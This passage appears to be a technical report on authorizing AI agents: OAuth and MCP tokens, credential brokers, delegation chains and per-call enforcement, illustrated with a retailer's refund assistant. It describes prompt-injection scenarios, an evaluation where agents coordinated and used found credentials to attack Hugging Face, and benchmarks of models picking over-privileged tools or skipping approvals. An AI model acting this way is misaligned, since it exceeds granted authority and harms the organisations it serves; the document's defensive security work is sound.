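2. The worker logs in there, so the assistant never handles the password.
3. The authorization server displays the request, for example "issue refunds on your behalf", and the worker approves or refuses.
4. The browser returns to the assistant with a one-time code.
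5. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token.
6. The assistant attaches the token to each request it makes to the payment service, which checks the token before acting.

The code in step 4 passes through the browser, where another program might copy it. The assistant therefore generates a secret at the start, sends only a scrambled version of it in step 1, and sends the original in step 5. A program that copies the code can't get a token without the original secret.

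In step 3, the worker may believe they are approving an $84 refund on order 7731, but the scope on the screen, `refunds:create`, permits any refund. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets the client ask for the specific order and amount if both the authorization server and the service support it. NIST points to the extension as a response to coarse scopes.

### The refund assistant's token

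Many authorization servers write access tokens as JSON Web Tokens. Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026), in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices*, describe these as sets of claims, or named statements, that the issuer can sign or encrypt. The planner's token for the payment service could contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "support-worker-27",
  "client_id": "refund-planner",
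  "aud": "https://payments.retailer.example",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order_id": "7731", "max_usd": 84 }
  ],
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "jti": "b7e1-512-01"
}
```

The first three fields name the authorization server that issued the token, the support worker, and the agent acting for the worker. The authorization server signs the whole token, and the payment service checks the signature, so changing 84 to 8,400 makes the token invalid.

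The audience field, `aud`, names the only service that should accept the token. Suppose an attacker has taken over the mail server. When the planner calls it to email the customer, the attacker receives a genuine token and tries it on the payment service. The payment service sees that `aud` contains the mail server's address instead of its own and refuses the token. The attacker can't edit the field without breaking the signature. Without this check, the least secure of the four services could expose the other three. The check does little for a retailer that puts all its tools behind a single address, since they would all accept the same token.

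The `scope` field holds the broad category, and `authorization_details` holds the narrow limits, which the payment service has to compare with the arguments of each call. The grant also allowed only one refund. The token can't enforce that limit because it stays the same however often the planner uses it, so the service has to record the token's unique number, `jti`, and refuse a second refund with the same number.

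The last two times are in seconds since the start of 1970. They are 600 apart, so the token expires ten minutes after the authorization server issues it. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy and how long a token keeps working after someone withdraws the permission behind it. A service that checks signed tokens by itself doesn't contact the authorization server on every call, so it has no record that a manager cancelled the grant a minute ago. It could go on accepting the cancelled permission for up to nine more minutes with a ten-minute token, or for most of a day with a token that lasts a day.

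Software can make hundreds of calls in the ten minutes before a token expires, so a short life doesn't replace the other limits. Some tickets also take longer than ten minutes. The grant for ticket 512 can last an hour, which would take six tokens in a row. To renew a token without asking the worker again, the assistant can use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it sends only to the authorization server. Renewal is a good moment to check whether the ticket is still open. But anyone who steals the refresh token, and anything else the assistant needs to use it, can keep getting new access tokens until the authorization server stops issuing them.

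The token in the example is a bearer token, so anybody holding it can use it at the payment service until it expires. A further extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps. The agent signs each request with this key, so a copied token is useless without it. NIST recommends this method to protect against token theft. On 15 September, NIST (2026) also finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

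### The MCP rules of 28 July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* applies OAuth to MCP, with the MCP server acting as the service and the authorization server as a separate party. Following it is optional, so a server that requires no token can still conform to the protocol, even though MCP's rules for tools require some form of access control.

The rules cover servers that a client reaches over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its environment (the settings a program receives when it starts) rather than use the OAuth steps. In practice, that can mean an API key in a configuration file, with no consent screen, audience or expiry date. NIST reports that keys and tokens are often stored unprotected in such files. Li and colleagues found that MCP servers usually run on a person's computer, so a lot of MCP use probably falls outside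 the stricter rules.

Under those rules, a client must name the server it wants to use both when it requests authorization and when it requests the token. The server must confirm that it is the token's intended audience, and must not accept or pass along any other token. If the retailer's payment server has to call a bank, it needs a separate token for the bank and can't forward the planner's.

The July revision mostly tightened existing rules. A client may now use many servers and several authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one authorization server could try to obtain an authorization code issued by another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that clients must now check the issuer's name in a response if it includes one. If the name is missing and the authorization server had not indicated that it would send one, the client continues. A future revision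 will probably make the name compulsory.

The rules for choosing scopes are weaker. Clients should request only the scopes they need. When a client first calls without a token, the server should refuse and list the scopes that the call requires. If the server omits that list, the client should request every scope in the published `scopes_supported` field.

Suppose the payment server's developer forgets the first list and fills in the second like this:

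```json
{
  "scopes_supported": [
    "refunds:read", "refunds:create", "refunds:delete",
    "payouts:create", "customers:export"
  ]
}
```

A client that follows the rules will ask for all five, and the support worker will see a screen requesting permission to export customer data to pay an $84 refund. Under the protocol, the field is meant to hold the smallest set that basic use requires, but its name could easily lead a developer to list everything the server supports. Neither lapse breaks a mandatory rule. The retailer's best protection is its authorization server, which can limit the planner to `refunds:create` whatever the client requests.

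An agent that needs more access later can ask for it. If its token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the call and name the scopes required. The client then requests a new token covering those scopes plus all the ones it requested before. This prevents a client from losing its permission to read when it gains permission to write, and it saves the user some prompts. It also means that permissions build up over a working day:

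| Time | The assistant's job | Scope the job needs | Scopes the token covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Check an old refund | `refunds:read` | `refunds:read` |
| 09:20 | Delete duplicate test records | `refunds:delete` | `refunds:read`, `refunds:delete` |
| 10:40 | Pay a refund | `refunds:create` | All three |
| 14:00 | Check the refund history for ticket 512 | `refunds:read` | All three |

If ticket 512 contains a planted instruction to delete the refund history, the assistant can carry it out at 14:00 without anyone being prompted, because it already has every scope it needs. The worker approved deletion almost five hours earlier, for a different job.

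Short-lived tokens don't solve this on their own. The assistant's token may be three minutes old, but if it was renewed automatically with a refresh token, it still relies on consent from 09:20. Tabata notes that agents can continue working long after the user's last involvement, which is why the revision clarifies how clients request refresh tokens.

The MCP rules describe how a client adds scopes but not how it gives them up. The authorization server can make up for this because it controls what it issues and doesn't have to provide a refresh token. The retailer could have it issue `refunds:delete` alone, in a separate token that expires after ten minutes and that the assistant can't renew. Microsoft similarly recommends a minimal standing role, with extra privileges that end when the job finishes.

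Asking the worker to approve every scope again would bring back the problem of people approving prompts without reading them. NIST compares this problem to "MFA bombing", in which attackers send login prompts until a tired victim accepts one.

### Keeping credentials out of the agent

All of this assumes that the agent holds its tokens, but a separate program called a credential broker can hold them instead and add the right one to each outgoing request. For example, the planner produces a call to `issue_refund` with an order number and an amount. The broker confirms that the call came from the planner, obtains a ten-minute token from the authorization server, attaches it and forwards the request. The planner receives the payment service's answer but never sees the token.

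If a planted sentence tells the planner to print its password in an email, the planner has no password to reveal. Tokens also stay out of the conversation history, which may end up in logs or with the company that supplies the model. The broker also helps with older services that accept only permanent API keys. A permanent key is still a poor credential, but the broker keeps it in one protected place where the retailer can replace it and the agent can't copy it.

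The broker has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can run code might read the memory or files of a broker running under the same login. In its response to NIST's concept paper, Project Navi proposes three separate containers, or isolated environments, for coding agents. One holds the untrusted agent, one holds a hardened broker, and one holds the component that has the privileges to carry out the work.

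An agent can still misuse the access it gets through a broker. If the planner follows the planted instruction and asks for $2,000 on order 4410, a broker that only attaches credentials will attach one and become a confused deputy itself. Either the token must carry the limits for ticket 512, or an enforcement point must check the call before it goes out. The broker also holds every credential, so anyone who breaks into it may get them all.

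Credentials that the broker doesn't hold remain a problem. Biometric Update's article on the Kantara Initiative describes an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had set up a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to gain further access. Brokering the agents' own credentials would not have removed the ones they found. Clearing old keys out of files would help, as would short lifetimes, because an expired credential is useless to whoever finds it.

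Users can also undo the protection by typing a password into the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to collect passwords, and the MCP specification warns against using it for sensitive information.

### NIST's agent identity project

The advice above comes from several organisations, and there is still no standard design for combining it. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems with commercial products, is working towards one. In its February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues invited comments until 2 April on questions including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how to link those actions to a human's authorization.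 They proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, and limited the project to agents inside organisations, excluding those from untrusted sources.

According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that about 650 responses came in by email, most with dozens of pages attached. More respondents wanted to adapt today's standards than to replace them. NIST also decided to include agents that consumers use.

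A separate NIST request for information about securing agents drew similar answers. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised filings from companies such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare, which wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. They agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies sell identity products, which weakens their agreement as evidence, but independent researchers such as Surapani and colleagues recommend similar measures.

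On 27 October, Booth (2026), writing with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have an accountable identity distinct from the people it works for, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should be decided separately from what it chooses to attempt, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles are meant to work together, so stopping a confused deputy, for instance, takes delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and access decisions that follow fixed rules. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet every principle.

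The demonstration has not happened yet. The listing for a 10 November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), described it as planned. In mid-November NCCoE was still inviting comments on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) The final product will be a practice guide with architectures and build details from NIST's laboratory.

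## Passing authority from one agent to another

To finish ticket 512, the planner needs the lookup sub-agent to read order 7731. When the sub-agent calls the order service, the service must determine what this new caller may read and on whose behalf. The planner can pass on its whole token, obtain a narrower one for the sub-agent, or pass no authority.

### What each choice does to the sub-agent

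The easiest way for a planner to delegate is to pass its whole token to the sub-agent, which can then do everything the planner can do with it. The planner can't remove permissions from the token first because it is signed. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a user who asks a group of five agents for the salary of a project's lead. The agents that look up projects receive the user's full token, including access to personnel records. If one of them mistakenly produces a command to delete the project, the service accepts it.

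In the refund assistant, the order service would also record every read under the planner's name. The proof-of-possession keys from the previous section block this shortcut, unless a developer gives the sub-agent the planner's private key as well.

Sub-agents can inherit memory as well as tokens. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. A standard installation started sub-agents without limiting them to the resources their role needed, let them inherit the parent's memory without limit, and let one sub-agent shut down another that it had no authority over. Attacks on these weaknesses also worked with models from five other vendors, which suggests the framework is the cause. If the refund planner shares its memory, the sub-agent reads the customer's message and anything planted in it, even though it needs only an order number.

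An agent can safely delegate a task without passing on any authority if the sub-agent has none of its own. For example, a sub-agent that drafts an email to a customer needs some text to work from but no credentials. Delegating this way is unsafe when the sub-agent has a standing account, because it then uses that account for whoever asks. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a planted request for a payment. The agent hands the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading, and the sub-agent pays with its own valid credential.

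A narrower token avoids both problems. Either the authorization server issues it, or the planner derives it from its own token.

### Token exchange records the chain

The established way to get a narrower token from the authorization server is OAuth token exchange, standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation, where the service can't tell the agent from the support worker, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token names both the agent and the worker.

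The request for a delegated token includes a subject token, which represents the person the work is for, and an actor token, which represents the agent that will act. It can also name the target service and the scopes wanted. A request with a subject token alone can only produce impersonation. After an exchange for ticket 512, the sub-agent's token could contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
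  "sub": "support-worker-27",
  "aud": "https://orders.retailer.example",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796119500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-planner" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the current actor, and each nested `act` field names an earlier one. The record, read from the inside out, shows that the planner acted for worker 27 and then handed work to the sub-agent.

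If the server had written `orders:read orders:delete` in the scope field, the sub-agent could delete orders, but the record of actors would be the same and the token would still conform to the standard. Jones and colleagues suggest using the scope field to limit abuse but don't require each token to be narrower than the last. They also instruct services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding on access, because those entries are only informational. The `may_act` field can limit who may act for the worker, but not what they may do.

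The sub-agent's new token can outlast the planner's, and cancelling the planner's token doesn't cancel the sub-agent's unless the server's developers build that in.

The retailer can solve much of this with a policy on its own authorization server, which could refuse to issue a token with more authority or a later expiry date than the one presented. That works as long as every service trusts the server, but the order service can't check that the server followed the policy because it never sees the planner's token.

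Even the history may be unreliable. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up posted to a mailing list, points out that nested entries have no signatures of their own. Someone with two genuine tokens could combine steps from both into a chain that never happened. Because the server signs each finished token, an attacker would presumably have to get a server to issue the combined chain. A server might do so if it copies the history from its inputs without comparing them. The payment log could then attribute to worker 27 a refund that a different worker's agent requested.

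### Agent delegation tokens

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) addresses the start of the chain, where a person authorises an agent. It builds on OpenID Connect, the layer that adds user login to OAuth, and uses three tokens. An ID token describes the user, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two, for example by including a hash (a short code computed from a token's contents that changes if the contents do).

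The delegation token should include an expiry time or a location for checking whether the user has withdrawn it. It can also include the agent's goal and the address of a log. A service that trusts the login provider can verify all three tokens to confirm that this user authorised this agent. The verified tokens are stronger evidence of this than a name in an `act` field.

Scope limits are optional. South and colleagues separate limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on the resources an agent may use, and propose translating a user's instructions into structured permissions that people can review. This covers the worker's grant to the planner, but the handover to the lookup sub-agent happens seconds later, when the worker may not be there to sign anything.

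*AI Identity* (April 2026) concluded that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who started the chain.

### Tokens that an agent can narrow itself

Veski and colleagues avoid a trip to the authorization server at each handover by using macaroons, an older kind of token that anyone holding it can restrict further. Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a secret and a piece of text into a code. Computing the code is easy, but working back from the code to the secret is infeasible. For ticket 512, the chain could look like this:

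```
sig0 = HMAC(root secret, "request=512")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "order=7731")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "action=read")
```

The planner holds `sig1`. It adds "action=read", computes `sig2`, and gives the sub-agent only the three lines of text and `sig2`. The sub-agent can add a fourth restriction in the same way. It can't remove "action=read", because a valid token without that line needs `sig1`, which the sub-agent never received and can't work out.

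In the researchers' tests, creating a narrower token this way was 30 times faster than token exchange and used as little as a third of the bandwidth. The system still needs starting permissions, which the researchers' software chooses by comparing the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions. It found the right set about 90% of the time. The design also assumes that the agents' code behaves as intended, but does not assume this of their models.

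Checking a macaroon requires the root secret, and anyone who has that secret can also create new tokens. Services in CAPMAS therefore send tokens back to the central identity server for checking. Several 2026 proposals use public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token with a key that cannot create one. These proposals are not standards. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Each version expires after six months.

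- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, propose a new field that holds a verifiable record of each handover. The four authors work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, keep the authorization server and add rules for preserving and checking the chain. Their six versions differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose.
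- Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, lets a token's holder derive another with equal or less authority, down to particular tools and arguments.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, from Huawei, similarly let one client sign a restricted token for another without contacting the server.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) specifies how a service should check such a chain. The service verifies every signature, confirms that each token contains a hash of its parent, and compares each token's authority and expiry time with its parent's. The hash prevents splicing because it ties each token to one parent. The check fails if a child token lacks a limit that its parent has, because a missing limit means no limit. A planner with `max_usd: 84` can't create a valid child token that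 leaves out `max_usd`.

Software also needs an exact rule for deciding which of two permissions is narrower. Under Asor's rule, `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`, which a check of only the first three letters would accept.

These checks stop a sub-agent from receiving more authority than the planner has, but they don't make the planner pass on less. In Niyikiza's design, a child token with the same authority as its parent is valid. A planner that follows a planted instruction, or that was built in a hurry, can still give a sub-agent all of its authority.

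### The narrowing rule in *Bounded Agents*

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, takes that choice away from the planner. At each handover, software outside the agents combines the parent's scope with a scope that the organisation has set for the child's role. A scope here has four parts: R, the permitted resources; A, the permitted types of action; D, the permitted classes of data; and X, the forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. Combining two scopes gives:

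(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A child agent keeps a permission only if both its own scope and its parent's contain it (∩), and it is bound by every prohibition in either scope (∪). Both operations narrow the child's authority, because adding prohibitions also reduces what it can do.

For ticket 512, the planner's scope covers all four of the assistant's tools. The retailer has also written a lookup role that suits any ticket, with `read_order` and `read_stock`, a tool for checking what is in the warehouse. If each tool counts as its own type of action, the calculation is:

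| Part of the scope | Planner, for ticket 512 | Lookup role, for any ticket | Lookup sub-agent, for ticket 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Ticket 512, order 7731, its customer's email address | All orders, all stock records | Order 7731 |
| Actions | `read_ticket`, `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_email` | `read_order`, `read_stock` | `read_order` |
| Data classes | Customer messages, order details | Order details, stock levels | Order details |
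| Forbidden combinations | Refund an order and change its bank details | Read an order and post to a website | Both |

The sub-agent can't pay refunds because its role doesn't include them, and it can't check stock because the planner never had that permission. Its broad role does no harm here because the planner's scope limits it to one of the 200,000 orders. Muruaga's design doesn't cover limits on single arguments, such as the $84 cap, so those have to come from the token or the service.

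The earlier grant gave `read_order` to the sub-agent alone. Under this rule, the planner needs it too, or the intersection would be empty. The retailer can leave `read_order` out of the planner's tool list, so that it stays out of the model's context, and still include it in the scope that the software uses for handovers.

### Budgets, and why exposure can't grow

Muruaga adds six ceilings, which software tracks from the start of the session:

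- the number of handovers;
- total exposure;
- irreversible effects;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- combinations across different domains;
- computing cost.

Agents can't change usage ceilings. A child agent's ceiling can't exceed its parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child's ceiling from the start.

For the exposure budget, the organisation gives each resource r a score from 0 to 1, called blast(r), based on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to undo, and how sensitive the data is. An agent's exposure is the set of resources that are in its scope and whose scores fit within its remaining budget:

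exposure = R ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling − used}

Muruaga proves that a child's exposure is always a subset of its parent's. The proof starts with the support worker and the planner:

1. The planner's resources are an intersection that includes the worker's, so R(planner) ⊆ R(worker).
2. Ceilings can't rise, so ceiling(planner) ≤ ceiling(worker).
3. The planner inherits what the worker has used, so used(planner) ≥ used(worker).
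4. Subtracting, the planner's remaining budget is no larger than the worker's. Any resource whose score fits the planner's budget also fits the worker's.
5. Both parts of the planner's exposure are therefore subsets of the worker's, and so is their intersection.

These steps apply to any two parties, so they cover the planner and the sub-agent and every later handover. By induction, exposure can't grow at any point in the chain.

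Suppose the planner has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.1 reading the ticket, leaving 0.9. Muruaga's suggested default cuts the ceiling to 70% at each handover, so the sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.7, inherits the 0.1 already used, and has 0.6 left. In Muruaga's examples, a customer's personal record scores 0.72. The planner could therefore read one, but the sub-agent could not, even though that is its only task. The retailer could raise the ceiling, but it would do better to give a lower score to a reply containing only the item, price and delivery status, because that information is less sensitive.

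The proof depends on the narrowing rule, budget totals that carry over, and each resource having the same score throughout the chain. The totals must also stay current. If the planner uses another 0.5 after the handover, it has 0.4 left while the sub-agent still has 0.6, and step 3 fails unless the software also adds the 0.5 to the sub-agent's total.

The result also allows exposure to stay the same at every step. It limits how much an attacker who takes over the sub-agent can reach, but an attacker who takes over the planner gets the planner's exposure. Nobody has yet checked the proof by computer, though it is short enough to follow by hand. Muruaga's implementation gave the expected result in all 99 test chains of two to eight handovers.

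The proof depends on the software that calculates the scopes. Muruaga assumes that attackers can't compromise the identity provider, the policy software, the gateway that every tool call passes through, the approval service or the audit store. If the planner could calculate the sub-agent's scope itself, or reach the order service without going through the gateway, the proof would not apply to what happened.

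### Where narrowing isn't enough

Each parent can have several children, and the proof only compares a child with its own parent. Suppose the planner, allowed to refund $84, starts three payment sub-agents with an $84 limit each. No sub-agent's limit exceeds the planner's, but the customer could receive $252. The payment service's earlier safeguard, refusing a second refund on the same token number, doesn't help because each sub-agent has its own token. Asor's design leaves control over the number of children to the surrounding system.

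*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) requires the budgets of child agents working at the same time to add up to no more than the parent has left. It also requires the software to update the totals in a single step, so that two children can't both spend the same remaining money. The payment service should also count refunds against the original grant, which requires an identifier shared by all the tokens.

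If the customer decides she would rather have a replacement than $84, the sub-agent needs `read_stock`, which its role allows but the planner's scope doesn't. Adding `read_stock` to the planner's scope would fix this ticket, but repeating that fix would eventually give each planner every permission that any of its sub-agents might need. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends getting a new grant from an independent authority instead of treating it as if the parent had delegated it. The retailer's authorization server could give the sub-agent read-only access to stock for one product and name the support worker as the person the sub-agent serves.

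That server can't rely on the agent's account of its needs when judging the request. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) warns that an attacker who has altered the agent's plan has also altered what the agent appears to need. The server can instead check the retailer's own records, for example to confirm that the product is the one in order 7731.

If the retailer discovers that the planner has followed a planted instruction, the sub-agent's token remains valid and narrower than the planner's. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most authority a handover allows from what an agent should be able to use now, and argues for restricting downstream agents after a security event without waiting for ordinary revocation. Stopping the planner may not stop the sub-agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that they can keep running unnoticed after their supervisor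 has gone, and recommends passing the stop signal down the chain.

### When the chain leaves the organisation

Suppose the parcel for order 7731 never arrived, and the planner asks an agent at the courier company for proof of delivery. The courier has no reason to trust the retailer's authorization server, and the retailer does not control the software that protects the courier's records. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) finds that no widely deployed mechanism lets one organisation check a delegation chain from another without calling back to that organisation.

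The courier first needs the retailer's public key. Getting a key is easy to automate, but confirming that it belongs to the real retailer requires initial trust that, as Reece acknowledges, no mechanism can remove. The two companies only have to establish that trust once if the retailer signs each new key with the old one.

The courier can check the signed chain locally instead of asking the retailer to confirm every request. Asking would slow each call, stop work whenever the retailer's server was down, and show the retailer each time its agent's authority was used. Cancellations take effect later with local checks, but short-lived tokens limit the delay. Reece would also have the courier refuse requests when its list of cancelled tokens is too old.

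The courier must also decide separately whether the planner may request proofs of delivery and whether the person it acts for has a right to this parcel. If the courier checks only the planner's permission, someone could get the planner to fetch another household's signature and address. Reece therefore wants the identity of the person behind the request to be passed along the chain in a form that no agent on the way can alter. Jones and colleagues allow a pseudonym in place of the worker's name.

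A requirement for human approval should also persist when authority passes from one agent to another. If the retailer requires a person to approve any compensation claim above $500, no agent along the chain should be able to drop that condition. The developers of two systems reported to Reece on how far they met this requirement, and neither system yet carried the condition inside the delegated authority itself.

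Even a perfect chain proves only that the authority presented was valid. If the planner also has a saved login for the courier's website, it can bypass the chain. The retailer has to remove such logins, and the courier has to refuse them when they come from an agent.

Until a standard exists, it is probably safest for the retailer not to delegate its authority to the courier's agents. The planner can use a business account with the courier that can only read the delivery status of the retailer's own parcels, and send only the parcel number. The courier's agents then work under the courier's authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises each agent to check, when it acts, that its own principal authorizes the request, particularly after a handover, delay or retry. This arrangement makes requests harder to trace, because the retailer's record ends with the request and only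 the courier records what happens next.

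## Checking each tool call before it runs

The sub-agent's narrow token limits what it can reach, but an agent may still have several ways to do the same job. Suppose the retailer later connects a general tool, `manage_orders`, which can read, change and delete orders. The sub-agent could then get the price of order 7731 through either `read_order` or `manage_orders`. If agents reliably picked the narrower tool, the retailer could leave the choice to them.

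### Whether agents pick the narrower tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios ranging from database work to healthcare. In each one, the agent gets a task and six tools, three with low privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can finish the task. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, and the reviewers discarded scenarios where a low-privilege tool could not finish the task.

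The agent has up to five turns. The test makes low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. A careful agent would try again or move to another low-privilege tool. A case counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a high-privilege tool while it still has an untried low-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of cases. The small open models Qwen3-8B (64.9%) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (55.9%) had some of the highest rates, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models did this much more often after a low-privilege tool failed. Across 544 cases, GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5, but it switched to one in 13 cases after one low-privilege tool failed and in 35 cases after two failed. About nine in ten of its 53 uses therefore followed a failure.

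The models were most likely to take administrator powers or skip an approval or validation step, and least likely to extend an action to more people or systems than the task involved. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, skipped one of these steps in 45.7% of the scenarios that offered the chance but extended its action too far in 13.1%.

Ordinary safety training did little to stop agents from choosing over-privileged tools. After Yang and colleagues trained agents to refuse harmful requests, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model became much safer by the usual measure, yet its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from choosing low-privilege tools among those permitted. Telling agents to prefer low privileges and to retry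 before escalating helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

Training aimed at the problem worked better. Models learned from examples of careful tool choice and were then rewarded for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores on general tests barely changed. But the training scenarios followed the same design as the test scenarios, which may make the result look better than it is. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports similar training, but on an outside benchmark, FORTIS, over-privileged choices fell only from 43.28% to 40.72%.

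ToolPrivBench is a simulation. Real tools rarely come in sets of six that can all do the same job, and real agents work for longer than five turns. The companies behind several of the tested models have since released newer ones, which may choose tools better. Clearer tool labels might also help. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), MCP servers can already attach hints about a tool's effects, but the paper's literature search found no test of whether agents use them.

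ToolPrivBench's scenarios also contain no attacker. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* summarises a comparison of 27 models that read planted instructions disguised as part of the user's task. On average, the 15 flagship models attempted the forbidden action 18.9% of the time, and the 12 cheaper models 60.3%. A retailer with thousands of tickets a day has a strong financial reason to use a cheaper model.

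Written instructions can also disappear during a long task. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test of the summaries that agent software makes when a conversation grows too long. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints. An instruction such as "never refund more than the price paid" could be lost before the agent issues a refund, so the limit has to be kept where the model can't change or lose it.

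### Where the check sits and what it sees

An enforcement point sits between the software that runs an agent and the tools the agent calls. It receives the tool's name and arguments, and it can look up which agent made the call, for which user and under which grant. It then compares the call with a policy. Without an enforcement point, the software passes whatever call the model produces to the tool.

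Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a working example. When the model produces a tool call, Aegis pauses the agent, sends the call to a separate service and receives one of three answers:

- **Allow:** the tool runs.
- **Block:** the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives a refusal.
- **Pending:** a person sees the tool's name, its full arguments and any warning signs, then allows or blocks the call. The agent can't call any tool or its model until then, and the request times out after five minutes.

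To choose an answer, Aegis extracts all the text from the arguments, including text in nested structures. It compares the text with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as database commands that delete tables, and then applies the organisation's own policies. The patterns would not protect the retailer from the planted instruction in ticket 512, because a call that refunds $2,000 on order 4410 contains only an order number and an amount. The retailer would need a policy about refunds to stop it.

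The check can't stop a call that bypasses it. Aegis works inside the software that connects the agent to its model, and Yuan and colleagues state that it doesn't protect against calls made outside that software. A coding agent can also get around the check when a harmless-looking call, such as running a project's tests, starts a program that reads private files or contacts a website. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a lower-level check on each request that a running tool makes to the operating system or the network. A forbidden request fails with a permission error.

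The refund assistant doesn't run arbitrary programs, so the retailer can use a simpler arrangement in which the enforcement point is also the credential broker. An agent that calls the payment service directly then has no token to present.

A tool call must also stay the same between the check and its execution. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tested what happens when a file name points to a harmless file during the check and to a different file by the time the agent opens it. All the tested frameworks were vulnerable. Similarly, if a person approves an $84 refund and the agent can edit the call afterwards, the approval is worthless. The enforcement point should therefore keep its own copy of the call and run that copy.

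Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFEHARNESS* that an outside check examines the proposed call but not the poisoned text that led to it. This hardly matters for a refund, because a payment on order 4410 is wrong whatever prompted it. It matters more for `send_email`, because a rule can fix the recipient but can't easily distinguish a polite apology from a message that a planted instruction has filled with false promises.

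### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, which is ready-made code for connecting models to tools. None of the frameworks audited in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* authorizes each tool call by default. The audit covered the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

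The frameworks check a call's form. If `issue_refund` requires a number, they can reject text. But a form check would accept 840 in place of 84, or an attacker's account number in place of a customer's. The Stripe toolkit limits the types of action an agent can take, and the developer can restrict its key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks in all three. The audit didn't cover any checks on Stripe's own servers, and the defaults may have changed since June.

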